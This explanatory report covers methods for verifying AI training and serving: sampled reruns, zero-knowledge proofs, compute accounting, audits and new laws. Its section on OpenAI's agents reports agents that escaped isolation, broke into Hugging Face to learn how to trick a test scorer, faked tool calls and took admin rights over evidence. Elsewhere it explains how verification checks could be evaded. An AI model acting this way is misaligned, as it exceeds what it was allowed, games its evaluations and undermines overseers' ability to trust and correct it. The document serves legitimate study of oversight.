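Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the verifier re-runs ten at random, which takes 1% of the original computation. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the verifier has a 65% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1%, and one may be enough to swap in weights from another run. The verifier can improve the odds by starting with the segments in which the weights changed most. But Baker and colleagues still list detecting data and code designed to deceive a partial re-run as an open problem.

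If every segment of the transcript is correct, the recorded steps lead from random weights to the final model without a gap, so the developer could not have used other data in between. But the recorded data may include text that an undeclared model wrote, and the developer may have trained a second model with no transcript.

The verifier also has to see the weights and the data, or trust a protected system to examine them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that developers may refuse to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons.

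### A zero-knowledge proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed checking a run while keeping the data, the weights and the model's design secret. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computing needed for training by about 500,000. Their method needs far less because it proves only random samples:

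1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. It can also commit to a limit on total computing.
2. An auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed design.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps, which are devices that read the traffic on a cable, hash the data that passes between servers.
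4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries from it. The developer repeats the step and proves that these entries follow from the committed values and, where they crossed the network, match the recorded traffic.
5. Each step's proof updates a running total of the computing used.

If $F_t$ is the total number of operations after step $t$ and $f_t$ is the number in that step, the proof enforces

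$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t \quad \text{and} \quad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

Without the taps, a developer could invent consistent records for a computation that never happened. One gap in the design is that the taps can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

The auditor checks individual entries because Freivalds's method would reject honest results that contain rounding errors. If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a change that affects 1% of all entries is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. If the change affects only one entry in 100,000, the chance of missing it is about 95%.

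For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, costing about $100 million, the researchers estimate an extra cost to the developer of $2 million to $10 million. Most of this comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs. Large runs often split single layers across several GPUs, and existing ways of making this exact reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The estimate assumes that someone will write better software for this.

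Proving a single training step also takes a lot of computing. According to the paper's figures, it involves about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ elementary equations, and 1,024 GPUs could prove about $10^9$ a second. At that rate, one step would take about seven hours, so an auditor could check only a small sample of the steps in a run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight. Earlier systems have proved small training steps after converting the model to simpler arithmetic, but nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If such a proof is impossible, the method will need a new design.

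Accidental hardware faults are another difficulty. A run of this size would probably have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. The researchers don't yet have a test that distinguishes these errors from deliberate changes.

The design covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centers. Nobody has built the system either, so "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast.

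The limit $F_{\max}$ also applies only to one committed run. A company could prove that a run stayed below the limit and do a larger run without committing to it. Ruling this out requires evidence about all the company's chips.

### Accounting for all the computing

An account of computing compares how much work the chips could have done with how much verified work the company declares. It combines an inventory of chips, records of their workloads, and physical measurements.

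Chips are easier to count than datasets or algorithms. Baker and colleagues point out that chips are specialized and take up a lot of space in large data centers, while the other two fit on small disks. Shavit proposes that the countries that make the chips track each one from the factory, but hundreds of thousands were already in circulation in 2023, and governments may be unable to find some of them. To find undeclared data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. Builders, chip suppliers and maintenance staff would all know something about a large secret site.

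In Shavit's design for workload records, a chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of the chips listed in an inventory, so the sample can't include unlisted chips. The developer must then produce a training transcript that leads to the saved weights. If a forbidden run used 1% of the listed chips and left a copy on each, inspecting 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those copies.

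Rival governments might not trust each other's chips to keep accurate records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, therefore proposes network taps outside the servers. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, while the data center's owner keeps the full records. The verifier later selects random records for an isolated computer system to examine, and this system releases only the kind of result both sides agreed on beforehand. Inspectors or guards still have to make sure nobody has bypassed the taps.

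These records may include customers' prompts, so the obstacle to storing them is confidentiality rather than cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. They suggest letting large customers keep their own logs, or deleting the records after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong.

Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then has to calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe,

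$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task and the software.

Suppose a company runs a data center with 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour. The company declares one training run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the verifier confirms it.

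| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20.8 million | 0.8 million |
| 50% | 16.7 million | 4.9 million |

At 50% utilization, 4.9 million chip-hours would be enough for a second run almost 30% as large as the first. A verifier who assumed 50% would suspect an honest company that reached only 40% of hiding such a run, but accepting 40% as normal would let a dishonest company that reached 50% hide one. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization and helping honest companies reach it, which is reasonable but means giving technical help to a rival.

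The verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. The estimate depends on the type of work, the chip's speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. As a further check, the verifier can compare power use over time with the pattern that each declared workload should produce.

No account of AI computation can be complete. Statistical checks can limit how much a monitored machine could secretly communicate through its outputs, but Cankaya notes that they can't exclude it entirely, and that rounding differences the verifier can't explain might also hide extra computation. Small-scale computing also has to be left out. About 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule that covered a few dozen AI chips would require governments to watch people's home computers. The same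 percentage error also matters more as the total grows. An account that covers 98% of 10 million chips leaves out 200,000, far more than a large training run needs.

Even a good account of training would not show where the finished model goes. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetected and run them on consumer GPUs.

### What a pacing agreement would need

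In a pacing agreement, companies or governments would limit how fast they develop more powerful AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with such limits. How much they would help depends on the agreement's terms.

| Possible term | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Proofs or reruns of single answers |
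| A company runs a certain safety test before release | Proof that this test took place, with its result |
| A company owns no more than a set number of chips | A complete inventory, but no records of use |
| No training run exceeds a set amount of computing | Verification of each declared run, and an account that leaves no room for others |
| Companies report every large model they train | The same kind of account |
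| Only approved models run, even inside the company | Records of all workloads |
| Nobody uses approved models for banned purposes | Records of all workloads, including their content |

Proofs of single answers are enough to verify the first term because each customer can check their own answers. The rule about internal models requires complete records because only the company's staff receive those models' answers.

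A limit on chip ownership requires the least monitoring, because the verifier can ignore what the chips do. But it would restrict harmless computing, and as algorithms improved, companies could still train more powerful models on the same number of chips.

Totals are also too coarse to check compliance with some rules. Cankaya's draft argues that the total computation used to train a model, or the split of a data center's work between training and answering queries, reveals little about whether the company runs only approved models. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies each pass through a model. It treats banned uses of approved models as the hardest violation to detect, because the model is legal.

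A company that wants to cheat on a treaty will look for the weakest check. Suppose the treaty's checks have a 99% chance of catching a false training transcript, a 99% chance of catching undeclared work in a known data center, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center. The company would build a hidden data center, and its chance of being caught would be about 20%, even with better cryptographic proofs.

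A complete shutdown of a known data center is probably easier to verify than a slowdown, because a power reading near zero has few other explanations. Baker and colleagues consider temporary shutdowns as an emergency measure while a verifier investigates a suspected violation. They warn that the economic cost could be high. A shutdown would also not affect an undeclared data center.

Most findings that raise suspicion would be less dramatic, such as a few million unexplained chip-hours or a hash that doesn't match. Cankaya warns in a draft that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but would deter nobody if companies could blame every violation on a fault. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site or workload, and only then demanding more intrusive access. The later steps work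 only if the verifier has the right to enter the building and question staff.

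## Auditors and regulators with access to the inside

Auditors who enter a company can read internal messages, question staff and find out why someone made a decision, none of which appears in a proof or a public log. But only a few people see this material, so everyone else has to rely on the auditors' competence, independence from the company and freedom to report what they find. People who doubt an audit can usually only ask for another one, because they can't recompute its result as they could a blockchain's.

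### What each kind of access can test

An auditor with query access sends prompts and reads the answers, like a customer. Companies sometimes give auditors more than customers get, such as the full text of the model's hidden reasoning. An auditor with access to the weights and internals can hash the model's file, run the model and read its intermediate values. The widest access covers logs, settings, contracts, other documents and conversations with staff.

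| Claim about an answer | Query access | Weights and internals | Logs, staff and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| These weights produced it | Detects large changes | A rerun can check it | Records of which file the servers loaded |
| Advertised precision | Often misses 8-bit versions | A rerun can check it | Server settings |
| Correct computation | Detects gross faults | A rerun can check it | Fault reports |
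| Sampling settings | Detects some violations | A rerun with the seed can check them | Request logs |
| True token count | Covers visible tokens only | Can test whether logged reasoning is plausible | Usage logs to compare with invoices |
| Nobody kept or read the prompt | Bait secrets can refute it | Almost nothing | Storage settings, access records, interviews |
| Nobody used the data or machine for anything else | Bait secrets can sometimes refute it | May show that a model memorized a prompt | Training records, contracts, network logs |

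The last column lists some evidence for every claim, but the provider writes its own logs and could falsify them. A deployment record might name the full model while the servers run a smaller one. The auditor can check for this by rerunning randomly chosen requests from the log on the full model's weights. Claims about retention can't be checked this way, so the auditor has to look for contradictions between several kinds of records.

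### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse part of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

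OpenAI gave them:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full reasoning
- conversations with nine of its researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help analyse the data

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they try to exploit known flaws in software. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

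The transcripts also suggest that most of the agents did it to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it, not to steal the answers. They already had a way to cheat, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never included that check.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Like a customer's receipt, each message pointed to a transcript that ought to exist. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

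The investigators could not have reached that conclusion on their first visit, when OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have relied on a sample skewed towards agents involved in the attack.

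### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some facts. The company attested that it had not redacted the transcripts and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from June 26 to July 6. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so they could not run it to test whether it would behave differently under slightly different conditions.

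The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that held the messages, which OpenAI did not copy until July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

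Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Readers of the report therefore have to trust the auditors' software as well as the auditors, and that software was a model that had taken part in the incident.

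The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The public has only OpenAI's own account of some of these matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents sometimes earned rewards for using unintended methods. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

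### What an outsider could have learned

Hugging Face could examine its own servers to see what the intruders had done there, and anyone could read the paper describing ExploitGym. But the agents' messages to each other and the reasons they gave for joining the attack were in OpenAI's records. Testing the outputs of a public service would not have helped, because customers had no access to the model behind most of the agents.

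Cryptographic proofs would not have revealed the problem either. A valid proof for every token the agents wrote would have shown only that the models computed those tokens correctly, which nobody disputes. This is a strong argument for inspection, because auditors can ask what a system was trying to do, whether staff followed procedures, and what a company failed to notice or report.

The argument against relying on an audit is that it covers a limited period and a selection of records, and other people can rarely repeat it. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Readers can't open the other transcripts to check whether those 30 are typical.

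### How independent the investigators were

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether anything important was missing. They stated that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers of such a statement still cannot see the missing material, but they learn how important someone who has seen it considers it to be.

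The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. However, they acknowledge that a company that regrets inviting investigators may not invite them again, and that other companies may be deterred too. Wijk and colleagues write that this concern affected their judgement calls about wording and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

In the online discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues against calling it independent, because OpenAI had so much control over the text and future access. The reader wants investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. Other readers reply that OpenAI let the team return twice, and that the report is much better than one by the company alone.

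The criticism seems more convincing about what the report omits than about what it includes. The investigators published much that embarrassed OpenAI, but the agreement kept them from pursuing some of the most important questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

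### Is the audited model the one customers get?

Suppose an auditor spends two weeks testing Model M at the provider's offices and is satisfied with it. The provider could still serve a smaller model to its customers. An auditor with access to the weights and the logs can check for this:

1. At the provider's offices, the auditor hashes the weights that they tested and keeps the hash.
2. Over the following months, the auditor buys answers at random times, through accounts that the provider cannot connect with the audit.
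3. The auditor returns, confirms that the weights still match the hash, and looks up the seeds and settings for those answers in the provider's logs.
4. The auditor reruns the prompts on these weights and compares the tokens, allowing for small rounding differences, as in Token-DiFR.

The provider could enter false seeds in the log, but this would be hard to exploit if each answer has a single short seed. A provider that served a substitute model would have to find a seed that makes the genuine model write nearly the same long text, and such a seed is very unlikely to exist. If the log instead contained a separate random number for every token, the provider could choose numbers to fit the substitute's answer.

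Without any seeds, the auditor can only run statistical tests on the outputs. A cryptographic proof tied to the hash would be stronger evidence for each answer it covers.

The timing of purchases also matters, because random checks work the same way for days as for answers. If the provider serves a substitute on 10% of days, an auditor who makes purchases on four random days has about a 34% chance of catching at least one of those days, and an auditor who does so on 30 random days has about a 96% chance. An annual visit announced in advance gives much less assurance, because the provider can put the right model back before the auditor arrives.

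The version an auditor tests sometimes differs from the public one for a good reason. OpenAI gave METR's team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safety restrictions, because the filters interfered with their analysis of the attack. An auditor may need such a version to find out what a model can do, but the results would not show how the public service behaves.

### Access that the law can compel

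OpenAI chose to invite METR. Axios reports that in August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so the company cannot simply choose which questions to answer.

The European Commission has broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model through its API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

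These powers could cover most of the evidence in the table above, but the Act's strictest duties concern the risks of a model, not whether each customer gets what the provider sold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act identifies high-risk models by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and ignores the computing used to answer requests. A customer who suspects a provider of serving a quantized model would probably have to rely on contract or consumer law.

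Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations to hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

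The company may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it examined, any conflicts of interest and any material failures to comply.

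Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also ask for the report, but the company may redact their copy too. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Unlike METR's arrangement with OpenAI, the Act does not require the auditor to state whether the redactions matter. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

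The audit covers the developer's duties under the Act, which mainly concern catastrophic risks. The developer must, for example, publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and issue a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. An auditor checking whether the developer issued these reports needs to know which models it released, and so has a reason to compare them with the models the developer tested. But the Act does not explicitly require this comparison, and it does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether quantization would count.

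The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue, and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act also protects employees responsible for safety who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and an employee may know about an omission that an annual audit would miss.

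California's AB 1405, a law about registering AI auditors, became final on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version covered only audits that another state law requires, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the final text keeps this limit, the registry alone will not lead to any audits of the largest models, because California's law on those models does not require audits.

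SB 813, another bill from the 2026 session, directs a state agency to set rules for selecting and regulating independent organizations that assess the risks of AI systems, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

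Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could watch a problem develop, whereas METR's team reached its agreement with OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack. How much outsiders could rely on them would depend on who chooses them, which records they can open without asking, and whether the company can edit what they publish.

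### What four large providers already offer

Regulators can only demand evidence that providers can produce. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI services, using product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22, 2026. The study covers Amazon in less detail than the other three companies. Ansari rated each method on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the more cautious rating when the evidence conflicted.

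A second person independently rated seven of the methods, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, and unweighted kappa was 0.53. Seven methods are too few for either figure to be strong evidence.

The seven verification methods received these ratings:

| Method | Rating | Companies offering it, of the three studied in detail | What is missing |
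|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term | 1 | Access through the ordinary model service |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires research | 0 | Fast enough proofs for large models |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research | 0 | Any commercial version |
| Signed tool calls and agent records | Deployable | 2 | Signatures that third parties can verify |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | 2 | Independent confirmation |
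| Logs of retrieved documents and citations | Deployable | 3 | Protection against tampering |
| Readable reasoning | Deployable | 3 | Evidence that it reflects the actual computation |

A method is rated "deployable" if some commercial version exists, even if it would not satisfy a sceptical regulator. All four deployable methods depend on the provider's honesty, and none would establish that the advertised weights produced an answer. The first three methods in the table could help establish that, but they have the lowest ratings.

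The result depends on which companies are included. Cohere and several smaller firms already sell inference in TEEs, so the technology is further along than the documentation of four large providers suggests. FlashProve appeared about two months after Ansari's paper. Given FlashProve's limits, "requires research" is still a fair rating for zero-knowledge proofs, but the accompanying timeline of five to ten years may be too long.

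Ansari also assesses how well each of the 20 methods would work against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a customer with few resources who tries to misuse a service. Against a provider with the resources of a state, 17 are inadequate, because almost all the methods depend on the provider's cooperation. The other three, TEE attestation, signed tool calls and limits on usage, offer only partial protection. Such a provider could also refuse to let inspectors in or decide which records they see.
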